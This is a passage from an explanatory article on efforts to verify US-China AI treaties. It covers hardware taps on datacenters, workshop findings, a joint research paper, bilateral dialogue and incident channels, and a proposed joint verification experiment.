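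The field is still very small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a Berkeley workshop, initiated by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, where about 40 people discussed how to verify AI treaties. They mostly agreed on a first system to build, but the field was short of skilled people and money. They also discussed whether to build demonstration taps from programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or from FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits), which are more secure. A successful trial with network cards would show that the method works, but not that it could resist an attack by a state.

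The participants disagreed about whether a proven system would change governments' minds. It would weaken a common argument for racing, that the other side would cheat on any deal. But some doubted this would be enough, since governments currently seem to think the benefits of faster AI outweigh the risks.

### What companies and governments have agreed

Industry support for building the tools grew in July 2026. Nolan reports that the signers of the "Pacing the Frontier" appeal included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted the effort to be international, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company's researchers had helped shape the letter. He has also talked to the White House about building such tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

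Cankaya's workshop had found almost nobody in mainland China working on treaty verification. Shih and colleagues' paper of 24 November 2026 is a sign of change, because Chinese and Western researchers wrote it together. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and note that the mechanisms vary in maturity. They also consider how the two countries could do research that both would trust. That research has to start before the third stage, because neither government is likely to install a tap that only the other side's engineers have tested.

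Official talks have moved more slowly. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. The previous one was in May 2024, according to Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In September, Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent presented the proposal as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The US kept chip export controls out of the talks.

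Xi's state visit later that month produced a regular AI dialogue and the incident channel. The official Chinese list of outcomes, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes both but does not mention verification. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American fact sheet did not define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

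Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Harack and colleagues expect little progress in verifying rules on AI in weapons, so the leaders' agreement to keep humans in charge of major military decisions would be hard to check. The exchange of views on AI risks is easier to check, because the researchers think states can already verify that kind of knowledge sharing, within political limits.

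The two governments have therefore not formally begun even the first stage, which would require them to declare their chips and sites to each other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the talks could produce "a channel rather than a process" unless capable agencies on both sides take over the work.

A small joint experiment, modelled on the 1988 one, could give those agencies work to do without committing either country to a limit. Each side could run a freely available model on a few racks, so there would be no secret weights to steal, and let the other side's engineers install taps and meters. Each host would then stage some violations for the visitors to find. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
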